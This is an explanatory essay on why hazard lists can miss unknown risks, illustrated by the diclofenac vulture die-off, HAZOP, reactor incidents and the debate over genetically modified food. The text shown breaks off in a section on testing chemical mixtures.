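# Unknown Risks and the Limits of Listing Hazards, with the Safety of Genetically Modified Food as a Case

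## What is a hazard list, and what is an unknown unknown?

In the 1990s, farmers in India and Pakistan began treating sick cattle with diclofenac, a cheap anti-inflammatory painkiller that doctors also prescribe to people. Vultures that ate the carcasses of treated animals died of kidney failure within days. The Oriental white-backed vulture, until then one of the most common birds of prey in the region, declined by more than 95 percent. Investigators first suspected a virus. Oaks, Gilbert and colleagues identified the painkiller as the cause only after feeding drug-treated livestock to captive vultures, as they reported in *Diclofenac residues as the cause of vulture population decline in Pakistan* (2004).

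Anyone who judges a drug, a bridge or a new food to be safe works from a list of the ways it could do harm, and can leave something off that list without noticing. Risk analysts call a hazard an unknown unknown when the people assessing a product have neither listed it nor tested for it because they have not thought of it. For example, researchers had studied the drug diclofenac widely in mammals, but a pharmaceutical scientist interviewed for Washington State Magazine's *An environmental mystery is solved but answer points to larger concerns* (2004), who called it "comparatively safe", knew of no such work in birds. Engineers and statisticians have long asked how much people leave off these lists, whether anyone can estimate it, and what a regulator should do about it. These questions have also contributed to a public dispute over genetically modified food, in which critics and defenders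 have argued for some thirty years about harms that no test was designed to find.

### The list and its place in an assessment

Safety engineers distinguish between harm, hazard and risk, which people often use interchangeably in ordinary speech. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who write standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a "potential source of harm", and a risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Diclofenac in a dead cow is a hazard to vultures. The risk depends on how many carcasses contain the drug, how often vultures reach them and how badly a meal harms the bird. If the farmer buries the cow, the drug is still as poisonous, but the risk to vultures almost disappears.

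A rival definition, common in project management, describes risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good effects as well as bad ones. Safety work mostly uses the narrower definition. SEBoK's *Risk Management*, an online guide for systems engineers, notes that this narrower definition ties risk to identified types of harm. Someone therefore has to identify those types of harm before applying the definition.

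That work produces the hazard list, the written set of hazards that an assessment has identified and will examine. Procedures differ between industries, but the order is nearly always to identify, estimate, decide and monitor. The textbook chapter *Hazard Identification* phrases the first step as a question, "What can go wrong?" ISO/IEC tells the assessor to start with the likely users, the intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, then look for hazards at every stage from installation to disposal. The assessor next estimates probability and severity, and decides whether the risk is tolerable. If it is not, measures to reduce it follow. The last step is monitoring. In *Steps needed to manage risk*, HSE, the British workplace regulator, tells employers to look again after an accident, a near miss or a change of equipment.

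Suppose a careful assessor had taken diclofenac for cattle through these steps. The list might have included side effects in the cow, injury to the farmer handling the syringe, and residues in meat and milk. The assessor would have estimated each risk, and the decision would have been based on those estimates, without considering vultures.

The arithmetic makes the point more sharply. An assessor who wants one figure for expected harm multiplies the probability *p* of each listed hazard by its severity *s* and adds up the products:

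*p*₁*s*₁ + *p*₂*s*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*s*ₙ

A hazard missing from the list adds nothing to this sum, and a reader of the total cannot tell it apart from a hazard whose measured probability was zero. In probabilistic risk assessment, the standard method for reactors and spacecraft, analysts calculate this type of sum by writing out a set of accident scenarios and adding their contributions. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett observe in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* that anyone who compares the result with a safety threshold without leaving a margin is in effect assuming that the risk left out of the sum is small.

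Monitoring can detect a harm that the hazard list missed, but only after the harm has begun. In the vulture case, the first sign was a decline in vultures at Keoladeo National Park in India, and most of the vultures were dead by the time anyone connected the decline to a cattle drug.

According to the ISO/IEC guide, "safe" properly means "protected from recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm", though the public often misunderstands it as protected from all hazards. The guide advises avoiding the word where possible, and suggests "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet". Even the precautionary principle, the family of rules for acting before anyone has proved harm, applies to "an identified hazard" in the definition given by the *Risk Lexicon* (2021) from OPSS, Britain's product-safety office.

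### Four conditions of knowledge

People who say that a danger was "unknown" may mean any of several things, and the remedy depends on which.

The probability of some hazards can be estimated reliably. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight gave the example of bursting champagne bottles. A producer who loses a steady proportion of bottles every year can enter the loss in the accounts as a fixed cost. Knight used "risk" only for cases like this one, where a person can measure the chance, and "uncertainty" for those where nobody can. Safety engineers use "risk" more broadly.

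Other hazards are listed with no probability, or with only a very rough guess at one. Once Oaks and colleagues had published, anyone could ask whether other painkillers killed vultures too. Each drug was a known unknown until further research answered the question. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci (2026), in *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss*, recount that ketoprofen and nimesulide turned out to be highly toxic to the same birds, while meloxicam did not. Guesses at unknown probabilities can differ widely. Benjamin and colleagues record that in 1982 one firm put the chance of losing the crew on a Space Shuttle flight at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later an analyst at another firm, making more use of data, estimated it at about 1 in 35.

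Some theorists reject Knight's distinction between measurable and unmeasurable probabilities. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who treated probability as a degree of belief, held that a person can put a number on any event by considering which bets on it they would accept. This argument is reasonable for the toxicity of ketoprofen. It helps less with the vultures, because a bet needs a described event, and nobody had described one before the deaths. Knight's distinction does not settle that case either, because it groups named hazards of unknown probability with hazards that nobody has named.

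An underappreciated risk is a known hazard that the people responsible judged much less likely or less serious than it was. Both Shuttle disasters are examples. In 1986 hot gas leaked past a rubber seal, an O-ring, in one of Challenger's booster rockets and reached the external fuel tank, which ruptured. In 2003 insulating foam broke off Columbia's tank at launch and punctured the edge of a wing, and hot plasma entered through the hole during reentry. Engineers already knew that O-rings could fail in the cold and that foam could damage the orbiter, but they underestimated both dangers. Benjamin and colleagues attribute this largely to the success of earlier flights and to models that nobody had properly checked, including the one that predicted foam damage.

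The last type of hazard is one that nobody has thought of, and it can arise from familiar things. In the vulture case, people knew about the drug, the cow, the custom of leaving carcasses in the open, and the bird, but they had missed the connection. Sumpter and Margiotta-Casaluci review four cases of severe chemical damage to wildlife, spread over seven decades, and conclude that the testing of the time predicted none of them. People can also watch a harm happen for years without knowing what the hazard is. In the American Pacific Northwest, coho salmon died in urban streams for decades before chemists found the cause, a compound called 6PPD-quinone. It forms when a preservative in car tyres reacts with ozone, and rain washes it off the roads. Zebrafish and fathead minnows, which laboratories commonly use for toxicity tests, are at least a hundred times less sensitive to it than coho.

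One missed connection can lead to others. With the vultures gone, carcasses went into rivers or fed dogs and rats, which spread disease to people. The economists Eyal Frank and Anant Sudarshan compared Indian districts that had suited vultures well with districts that had not. Death rates in the two groups moved in parallel before 1993, then diverged by an average of 4.7 percent. *The costs of species extinction* (American Economic Association, 2024), which summarises their study, puts the implied toll at more than 100,000 additional human deaths a year. This estimate assumes that nothing else drove the two groups apart at the same time. Still, it is hard to imagine any assessor of a cattle painkiller listing human deaths from the loss of vultures as a hazard.

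Writers on risk often group the last two conditions together. Benjamin and colleagues do so on purpose, because a risk model understates the danger in either case. *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) uses "black swan" for both an event nobody thought of and one that experts had dismissed as having negligible probability. This grouping is reasonable for estimating total risk but unhelpful for deciding what to do, because a second reviewer can challenge a low probability only if the hazard is on the list.

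### The history of the phrase

Most people first heard the phrase "unknown unknowns" on 12 February 2002, when Donald Rumsfeld, then US Secretary of Defense, used it at a press briefing to answer a question about the lack of evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorist groups with weapons of mass destruction. Engineers had already been using it for more than thirty years. Rumsfeld wrote that he had heard a version of it in the late 1990s from William Graham, who had once run NASA. In his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, he traced the idea further back, to Clausewitz and Socrates.

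Lighter (2011), in *unknown unknowns*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, mentions a possible use in a 1950 social-work journal but could not confirm it. The chemist Melvin Calvin spoke of the "unknown unknown" in a speech to graduates in 1962. The phrase caught on in American weapons-buying, where contractors had agreed to build aircraft and missiles at prices fixed before the engineering was done, and were losing heavily. In 1968 Hudson Drake of the manufacturer North American Rockwell, who took part in an industry study of the problem, distinguished the technical difficulties a contractor knew about from the "unanticipated unknowns". He said a contractor could estimate the cost of the first quite precisely but could not put any cost on the second, which mattered more. The Pentagon's official history, by the OSD Historical Office, gives the example of the C-5A transport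 plane, for which ordinary steel brakes proved inadequate and new beryllium ones had to be developed. Also in 1968, an American general, William Bunker, spoke of "the known unknowns, and the unknown unknowns", and by 1969 people in the trade had shortened "unknown unknowns" to "unk-unks".

Drake had an interest in the matter, because nobody is to blame for an overrun if surprises are unavoidable. The same official history describes an aircraft electronics system, the Mark II, whose estimated cost rose from $425 million in June 1966 to $1.09 billion in January 1968. It attributes the increase partly to unanticipated unknowns and partly to avoidable mistakes by the government and the contractors. When someone claims after an accident that nobody could have known, avoidable mistakes may also be part of the reason.

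By 1979 the phrase had moved from budgets to public safety. An engineer giving evidence to a Canadian inquiry into uranium mining argued that unknown unknowns might pose the greater risk simply because past experience gives no way to anticipate them. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) consider Rumsfeld's pair of terms more fundamental than the black swan, the term Nassim Taleb popularized for extreme surprises.

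### Unknown to whom?

Lighter defined an unknown unknown as an unknown "that nobody's even thought of yet", and another member of the mailing list replied that what one group does not know, another may. The objection is serious. i2Insights' *Looking in the right places to identify “unknown unknowns” in projects* reports that investigations of shuttle disasters, train derailments and terrorist attacks commonly reveal that somebody already had a crucial piece of knowledge that never reached the people in charge. Aven classes such cases separately, as "unknown knowns". An article in Aerospace America describes a less dramatic case, in which engineers inherit formulas and safety margins from earlier generations, and on a complex system there may be no team that understands how all the parts affect one another.

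If somebody has the missing knowledge, the solution is to ask more widely. Following HSE's advice to talk to workers and read old accident records is an easy way to do that. If nobody has it, only new research or the harm itself will reveal it. It is difficult to tell the two situations apart beforehand. Afterwards, the person who wrote a warning memo gets too much credit, because nobody counts the memos that warned of things that never happened. For diclofenac, the best evidence that nobody knew is that a specialist had heard of no research in birds. That is good evidence, but it doesn't prove that no vet or villager had ever noticed a dead vulture beside a treated cow.

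### What breeding, modification and editing do to a plant

The central question in the argument over modified food is whether the way a laboratory changes a plant differs in kind from what farmers have always done. A crop plant has tens of thousands of genes, stretches of DNA that mostly serve as instructions for making proteins. A conventional breeder crosses two plants, and each seedling receives a shuffled half of each parent's genes. The breeder grows many seedlings, keeps those with the wanted trait, such as resistance to a fungus, and repeats the process for years. These seedlings inherit other genes along with the wanted one, and the breeder usually does not know what most of them do. Since the last century breeders have also exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals, which alter the DNA at random, and picked out the useful mutants. Thousands of crop varieties began this way.

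Classic genetic modification adds a particular gene to a crop, often from a species that could never breed with it. Technicians deliver the gene using a soil bacterium that naturally inserts DNA into plants, or shoot it into plant cells on tiny metal particles. They then grow whole plants from the cells that took it up. Insect-resistant maize, for instance, has a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* and makes a protein that kills certain caterpillars. The developers know which gene they have added, but with these methods they do not choose where it lands in the plant's DNA, and it may interrupt or alter an existing gene.

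Genome editing changes DNA at a chosen spot. In the best-known method, CRISPR, a short guide molecule leads an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA, and the enzyme cuts it. The cell repairs the cut, often with a small error that switches the gene off. The enzyme sometimes also cuts a similar sequence elsewhere. The finished plant may contain no DNA from any other species and may look just like a natural mutant. The European Union groups editing with some related methods as new genomic techniques (NGTs), which alter a plant's own DNA or add genes from plants it could be bred with.

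Any of these methods can produce an unintended effect, meaning a change in the plant that its makers did not aim for. Food from modified crops became the standard dispute about untestable harms because whole populations might eat it for a lifetime, and because testers can give an animal a hundred times the normal dose of a purified chemical but not a hundred times its normal ration of maize. Critics could always name a harm that no study had looked for, and defenders could always reply that nobody had looked for it in conventionally bred maize either.

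## Why can a hazard list not be shown to be complete?

An assessor who has finished a hazard list should expect two questions: "Have you thought of everything?" and, if the answer is yes, "how do you know?" Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at the University of Bielefeld, calls the pair the completeness question (Ladkin (2005), in *Ontological Analysis*). Many safety engineers believe that nobody can answer the second half of it. Their reasoning runs roughly like this:

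1. Anyone who calls a hazard list complete is claiming that the product has no way of causing harm except those on the list.
2. That claim is a universal negative, and one counterexample refutes it. The dead vultures refuted any list of diclofenac's hazards that left them out.
3. There are two ways to establish a universal negative. One is to examine everything it covers. The other is to prove from general principles that no counterexample can exist.
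4. This one covers every way in which the product could cause harm. Nobody agrees on where that domain ends, because harm can come about through anything the product meets, including other species, local customs and later inventions.
5. A finite search therefore covers only part of the domain. A proof needs a premise about where the domain ends, and that premise is itself a claim about the world that may be wrong.
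6. So nobody can show that the list is complete, however long they search.

Some negatives can be proved, so it is wrong to shorten this argument to "you can't prove a negative", as people sometimes do. Anyone can prove that a room contains no elephant, because the space is limited and elephants are easy to recognise. With an unlisted hazard, nobody knows how far to look or what to look for. Physical laws rule out some harms without any search. A steel spoon can't explode at the dinner table, because nothing in it can release energy fast enough. But no single law rules out every way of causing harm, so the argument depends mostly on step 4.

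If "show" means "prove", no law of nature can be shown to be true either, since no finite number of experiments proves one. But people trust the conservation of energy because it has survived a great many attempts to find an exception, whereas a new product's hazard list has usually faced no such attempts when the assessor signs it. Experience helps, but slowly. *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, a survey of ten operating companies by Rushton, Gowers and colleagues, points out that some design faults matter even if they would cause a failure only very rarely. About fifteen years of trouble-free running would not be enough evidence that an installation has no such faults.

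### Completeness inside a model

Ladkin thinks the usual conclusion, that completeness is impossible, is too pessimistic. In a message to an engineers' mailing list (Ladkin (2016), in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*), he finds this conclusion odd because hazard-analysis teams spend so much of their time discussing whether their lists are complete. He advises stating an objective criterion, showing that the list contains every hazard the criterion covers, and then looking for things the criterion leaves out. A list that meets the criterion has relative completeness, meaning it is complete with respect to a stated model or set of categories.

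The hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is the best-known example. The chemical company ICI developed it in 1963. A team takes a drawing of a plant, picks one part and writes down what that part should do. The team then combines a property of the part, such as flow, with each of a fixed set of guide words. Every combination describes a deviation, and the team looks for its causes and consequences. Suppose the part is a pipe that should carry cooling water, with some rust inhibitor in it, to a chemical reactor:

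| Guide word | Deviation in the flow | One possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| No | No water arrives | The pump stops |
| More | Too much water arrives | A valve sticks open |
| Less | Too little water arrives | Dirt clogs a filter |
| Reverse | Water runs backwards | The pump stops while pressure is higher at the far end |
| As well as | Water arrives with something else in it | Oil leaks from the pump |
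| Part of | Water arrives without the inhibitor | The dosing tank is empty |
| Other than | Something quite different arrives | A fitter connects the wrong pipe |

Seven guide words applied to one property give seven deviations. Adding temperature and pressure makes 21, though a few are meaningless; a temperature cannot run backwards, for example. An auditor can tick off all 21, which proves that the team's list is complete for these guide words and properties.

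However, the proof doesn't cover the right-hand column. Rushton and colleagues list thorough coverage of deviations as one of HAZOP's advantages, but they warn that a team can discuss the right deviation and still miss a cause or a consequence. The proof also doesn't cover properties the team never selected. If the insulation around the pipe contains asbestos, applying guide words to flow, temperature or pressure won't reveal it.

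Machines with a finite number of states allow a stricter kind of proof. A traffic light with three lamps has eight combinations of on and off, and a programmer can check that the controller never produces red and green together. This check does not cover hazards outside the controller, such as snow covering the lamps. In the 1990s, Ladkin's group applied a similar method to a much larger system, a protocol for mobile phones. They began with an extremely simple description of what the system should do, which was to deliver items in the order they arrived. They added detail in small steps until they reached the real protocol, and proved in about a hundred pages that each version was faithful to the one before. Any remaining doubt about completeness then concerned only the first description, which was a few lines long and much easier to check than the whole protocol. Those lines might still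 fail to describe what people need, and Ladkin accepts that nobody can always settle this formally. He also cites research that traced most unwelcome incidents in mission-critical systems to inadequate requirements.

*OHA of a Pressure Tank*, a textbook chapter, applies Ladkin's method to a tank that takes in steam, a hydrocarbon and a catalyst. The analysis starts from a list of 18 objects, such as pipes, valves and the steam itself, together with their properties. In those terms, and leaving aside damage from outside, the tank can rupture only through sustained overpressure. The chapter acknowledges that a real tank might also burst at a lower pressure because of a badly riveted joint. Joints are not among the 18 objects, so this hazard cannot appear in the analysis until someone adds them.

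The chapter then adds a way to open the tank's two vents when the pressure gets too high. A computer opens one, and an operator who sees a warning light opens the other. The chapter breaks the links in the causal diagram one at a time and concludes that no single failure can disable both vents. But by its own description, one pressure sensor triggers both the computer and the warning light, so if that sensor failed, both vents would stay shut. The check missed this failure even though the model is small, which shows that a claim of completeness depends on how well it was checked.

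Drew Rae, another contributor to the mailing list, argued that this kind of internal completeness requires building a complete causal model of the system and keeping it accurate. Ladkin replied that engineers had once dismissed formal proofs about software as impractical too, and that several firms now routinely deliver critical software that is demonstrably free of run-time errors. He is right that the method achieves more than sceptics expect, but his example is a tank, which was built from drawings, and nobody has comparable drawings of a river, a vulture or a maize plant.

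Relative completeness is still useful in practice. According to *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses* (Taylor, 1981), an analyst should know which types of hazard the analysis has found and which remain uninvestigated. If a team records that it considered "flow, temperature and pressure", the next reviewer knows where to start looking for omissions.

### Adding "anything else"

An assessor can easily make any list complete by adding a catch-all entry. If the list reads "rupture, leak, fire, or anything else", every possible hazard falls under one of the four entries. The list is complete as a matter of logic, just as "it will rain tomorrow or it won't" covers every possibility.

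No laboratory can test for a catch-all entry such as "anything else" on a hazard list. To test for liver damage, a laboratory uses its known signs to choose an animal, a dose, a period and a measurement. "Anything else" has no signs, so no result could confirm it or rule it out. Each further test would examine a particular hazard that somebody had now named, and the catch-all would stay on the list unchanged, even after a thousand tests.

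HAZOP's last guide word, "other than", is nearly a catch-all. Primatech, a firm that trains HAZOP teams, defines it as complete substitution, in which no part of the intention is achieved and something quite different happens. It is more useful than a bare "anything else" because the team applies it to one pipe with one purpose, so they can start making suggestions. Even so, Rushton and colleagues found that catch-all guide words are hard to consider adequately.

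A catch-all is more useful in accounting than in testing. A project manager can set money aside for "other" without knowing what will go wrong. Several philosophers and economists have likewise given the catch-all a probability, to leave room in their theories for ideas nobody has had yet. Engineers disagree more sharply about whether such a probability means anything.

### South Texas, 1995

On 18 December 1995 a nuclear reactor at the South Texas Project shut down automatically after a transformer fault. In a shutdown the control rods, which absorb neutrons and stop the chain reaction, drop into the core under their own weight. Three of the 57 rods did not go all the way in, stopping less than three inches above the bottom. Wortman and Kee (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety*, use the incident to argue that nobody can calculate the probability of a kind of failure that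 nobody has yet discovered.

Investigators found that fuel assemblies of a new design became prone to buckling after at least one cycle of radiation. Engineers knew that parts inside a reactor gradually change, but not that the change could cause a problem in this kind of fuel assembly. The rods had passed the operators' test after the last refuelling, but that test timed each rod only from its release to the point near the bottom where it begins to brake, and the three rods stuck after that point. The transformer fault that exposed the problem was also unforeseen. It came from a wire that someone had pinched during maintenance. Other plants soon reported similar trouble with their rods.

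The rods had gone in far enough to prevent harm because their designers had allowed a margin. But a risk calculation made on 17 December could not have included the buckling, since nobody had described it.

Wortman and Kee turn this into a mathematical argument. They represent everything engineers know at time *t* as a collection of events, *F*ₜ, which grows as engineers make discoveries and never loses any events. A larger collection, *F*, contains everything relevant that anyone will ever find out. The buckling was in *F* all along but entered *F*ₜ only in December 1995.

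Let *T* be the moment when some undiscovered failure first occurs. A calculation can use such a moment only if people can tell at any time, from what they know then, whether it has already passed. Mathematicians call moments that meet this condition stopping times. The first frost of the winter is one, but the last frost isn't, because nobody can be sure when it occurs that another won't follow. An undiscovered failure has no description that anyone could check events against, so *T* is not a stopping time. Wortman and Kee conclude that the probability that a reactor's protection will be out of action at *T*, given *F*ₜ, is not well defined. Nobody can therefore compute it, and anyone who calculates a total risk tacitly assumes that no important failures remain undiscovered.

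Wortman and Kee's conclusion is more convincing than their derivation. Probability theory can handle events that present information does not settle. For example, a forecaster can sensibly give a 30 percent chance that tonight's frost will be the last. The forecaster needs a set of probabilities that covers the future as well as the past, and Wortman and Kee's model assumes that such probabilities exist for the whole of *F*. The obstacle is that no engineer has them. Forecasters can draw on a century of frosts, while the records of December 1995 contained no buckled assemblies.

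Omitting a hazard makes the estimated total risk too low, but an analyst who exaggerates the listed hazards can more than make up for the omission. Wortman and Kee therefore go too far when they also hold that quantitative risk analysis always gives results that are too optimistic.

### Betting on a surprise

An obvious objection to Wortman and Kee is that people often put odds on surprises. The bets that Ramsey and de Finetti had in mind need a described event, and nobody in November 1995 could have described the buckled assemblies. But "within ten years, engineers will find a way for this reactor's protection to fail that is missing from today's list" is specific enough for a bookmaker to settle the bet.

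Economists have developed this idea into a formal theory. Karni and Vierø (2014) model people who expect to learn things they cannot currently imagine, and show how such people can have consistent beliefs about how likely they are to discover an unknown consequence. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson similarly argue in *Beyond Uncertainty* that people can often predict that they will become aware of something new, even though they cannot predict what it will be. In one of their examples, Australian officials in the 1920s released a moth to eat the prickly pear, an invasive cactus, and it worked as intended. Other species imported into Australia have sometimes had worse results, so anyone who knows that history has reason to expect surprises from the next one, without being able to say what they will be.

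The two sides disagree about what a probability can be based on. Wortman and Kee require it to be calculated from present engineering information. Karni, Vierø, Steele and Stefánsson allow it to express a person's judgement, if that judgement is consistent with the person's other beliefs and choices. Neither side thinks the probability of an unlisted failure can be derived from the failures already listed. For someone who has to license a reactor, a personal judgement of this probability is better than implicitly treating it as zero. The judgement can justify a larger safety margin, but it doesn't show which part needs one. How far records of past omissions can constrain the judgement is a statistical question.

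### When the argument itself may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the subjective approach to reports that give a catastrophe a very small probability. Such a report, they point out, really gives the probability of the catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

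P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose the report calculates a risk of one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The formula gives

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a far more likely explanation than a one in a billion accident.

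A missing hazard is one such flaw. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, to release the energy of 4 to 8 megatons of TNT. It released 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the materials in the bomb.

The first figure of one in a thousand, the chance that the argument is flawed, has some evidence behind it. Ord and colleagues cite research on retractions in biomedicine, which estimated that journals would retract between one paper in a thousand and one in a hundred if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best. Flawed papers often escape retraction, so the true rate of serious error is probably higher, although physics may do better than medicine. The second figure, the risk if the argument is flawed, has much less evidence behind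 it, and the result depends heavily on it. If that risk is one in a million instead, the total is only about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to use here. The formula is therefore most useful for showing that the original estimate of one in a billion leaves the actual risk very uncertain.

If a report puts a risk at 40 percent, an error could as easily have made the risk look too high as too low. But if the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be at most one in a billion lower, while it could be far higher.

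Ord and colleagues also examine a real safety case. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, some people feared that it might create a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of the same matter. Physicists argued that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars, and they put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Their argument had around 30 steps. If each step had even a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the physicists' limit on the risk.

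In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw that experts had missed in an important argument for its safety. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe the Earth's destruction. They corrected for this and arrived at a risk below one in a trillion per year, which was lower than the original limit, so the flaw turned out not to conceal any danger.

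### Theories that nobody has thought of

Philosophers of science find the same difficulty in eliminative inference, which means accepting a theory because its rivals have been ruled out (Konstantinou (2022), in *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*). This reasoning is reliable only if the correct theory was among the candidates, and the French physicist Pierre Duhem doubted that anyone could ever declare that no other hypothesis was imaginable. Safety assessors reason in the same way when they list the ways a product could do harm, rule them out one by one and declare it safe.

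Duhem's doubt is a logical one, and a scientist can dismiss it by asking for an example of a better theory. The philosopher Kyle Stanford made it harder to dismiss by drawing on the historical record. In his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp*, he argued that scientists had repeatedly failed to think of theories that later scientists adopted, even though the evidence at the time supported those theories about as well as the accepted ones. He inferred that today's fundamental theories probably have unconceived rivals too. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth, which Ord and colleagues use as an example of a failed theory, shows how this can happen. Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He did not consider radioactive decay, which also produces heat, because nobody had discovered it yet.

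Chakravartty (2016) replies that a more selective form of realism can survive Stanford's argument. A selective realist believes only certain parts of a successful theory, such as the existence of particular entities, and accepts that later scientists may replace the rest. Similarly, a reader of a hazard list can believe each entry without believing that the list is complete.

The conclusion of the six steps is only that nobody can rule out a missing hazard. Stanford goes further and gives evidence that something is missing. But his evidence comes from fundamental science, which is a different sort of subject from a cattle drug or a water pipe. To make the same case about hazard lists, someone would have to go through old lists and count the hazards they left out.

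### When a new hazard joins the list

In the 1880s, French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away from the patients. Mosquitoes bred in the bowls and spread yellow fever. Once people understood the connection, they had to revise their beliefs about something they had never considered, and the standard theory of rational belief has no rule for doing that.

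In the standard Bayesian theory, a person spreads 100 percent of their belief over a set of possibilities. When evidence rules some of them out, the person removes those and scales up the rest, so the set can only shrink. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposes a rule for when the set grows. Belief moves to the new possibility from each old one in proportion to how much belief the old one held, so the ratios between the old ones stay the same.

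An investigator of the vulture deaths might give a virus a 60 percent probability of being the cause, a pesticide 30 percent and hunger 10 percent. A colleague then suggests a drug in the cattle carcasses, and the investigator gives it 50 percent. Under reverse Bayesianism, the other probabilities fall to 30, 15 and 5 percent, so the virus remains twice as likely as the pesticide. The rule only determines how these older probabilities change, and the investigator has to choose the 50 percent some other way.

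Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* gives examples in which following the rule would be a mistake. In one, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and he concludes that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for his birthday, which had not occurred to him. He now thinks an affair less likely than before, relative to the possibility that the two are simply warm friends. It is reasonable for him to change the ratio between these two old possibilities.

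The vulture investigator could be in the same position. Suppose the investigator had used two broad headings, "infection" and "poisoning", and had thought infection twice as likely. The suggestion about the drug reveals a new way birds could be poisoned, so poisoning ought to become more likely relative to infection, but reverse Bayesianism would keep the ratio at two to one.

Defenders of the rule can answer that "poisoning" meant something different before the drug came up, so the investigator is really comparing new possibilities with old ones. Steele and Stefánsson consider this reply artificial, and for practical purposes they seem right, since the investigator would have used the same word in both reports. They accept that the rule may work in narrower settings, such as a choice among mutually exclusive theories. Research on repairs continues. *Awareness revision and belief extension*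 (Roussos 2024) divides the process into two stages, in which a person first revises the set of possibilities and then extends their beliefs to it. Schipper (2025) allows a person who was almost completely confident in their old probabilities to drop them on becoming aware of something new.

If Steele and Stefánsson are right, learning of a new hazard can change what the old entries on a list mean. An assessor could simply add a line and scale the other figures if reverse Bayesianism were always right. After the discovery that diclofenac kills vultures, for example, every other painkiller that farmers gave to cattle needed to be re-examined, as well as diclofenac's own list of hazards.

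### Two conclusions that do not follow

An incomplete hazard list is still worth making, because people can use it to prevent the accidents it includes, and most safety engineering consists of preventing accidents that have happened before. A list also makes omissions easier to find. Nobody could point out that riveted joints were missing from the model of the pressure tank until someone had written down the model's 18 objects.

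A hazard list can be complete even if nobody can show that it is, just as a suspect can be innocent without being able to prove it. So it is a mistake to conclude, as some people do, that a list is missing something serious because nobody can show it is complete. Whether a particular list is likely to have a serious gap depends on evidence about the product: how new it is, how many people use it, how closely anyone monitors it, and how often lists for similar products have turned out to be wrong.

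The six steps contain no such evidence, and they apply to everything. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid people to drop a pencil, since nobody can prove that dropping it won't lead to disaster. They reply that nobody can prove that holding on to it won't lead to disaster either, and with no plausible mechanism on either side, the two worries cancel out. The same reasoning applies to a regulator choosing between two kinds of maize. Unknown hazards may lie in the modified crop, the conventional one, or the pesticide that a farmer would otherwise have sprayed. Anyone who counts this possibility against only one of them needs a reason to think that surprises are more likely there or would be worse.

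## Why can regulators not test for every possible harm?

Even with a complete list of hazards, regulators could not test for every one, because some tests would need more animals than any laboratory could keep or more years than anyone could wait. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), Weinberg used the term "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that scientists can state precisely but cannot answer in practice. One of his examples was the probability of a catastrophic reactor accident, estimated at one in ten million per reactor per year. To check that estimate directly, engineers would have to build about 1,000 reactors and run them for 10,000 years.

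Weinberg added that no finite experiment can prove anything in the environment totally harmless. Some defenders of modified food agree. In *Mendel in the Kitchen* (2004), the plant biologist Nina Fedoroff quotes the political scientist Robert Paarlberg making the same point. She also observes that people have long called a food safe because they have eaten it for years without known ill effects.

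### Combinations

People are usually exposed to several substances at once. A set of 100 substances contains 4,950 pairs (100 × 99 / 2) and 161,700 triples. *Analytic Complexity and Challenges in Identifying Mixtures of Exposures Associated with Phenotypes* (Patel, 2017) gives the number of sets of five as 75,287,520. These figures ignore dose and timing. If each substance in a pair can come at a low, medium or high dose, every pair has nine versions, for a total of 44,550. If the first substance can also arrive before, after or together with the second, the total is 133,650.

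Each test is expensive. *Statistical Aspects of the Design, Analysis, and Interpretation of Chronic Rodent Carcinogenicity* (2001), a draft guideline on cancer studies from the US Food and Drug Administration, recommends at least 50 to 60 animals of each sex in every group, usually for 24 months. Testing each of the 4,950 pairs with one treated and one untreated group would take almost a million animals. Companies have registered more than 350,000 chemicals and mixtures around the world, which would make about 61 billion pairs.

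The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on harmonised methodologies for human health, animal health and ecological risk* (2019) calls testing every mixture "practically unfeasible". Assessors usually predict a mixture's effect from its ingredients instead. The default method treats the ingredients as diluted versions of one another, so half a harmful dose of one plus half a harmful dose of another counts as one harmful dose.

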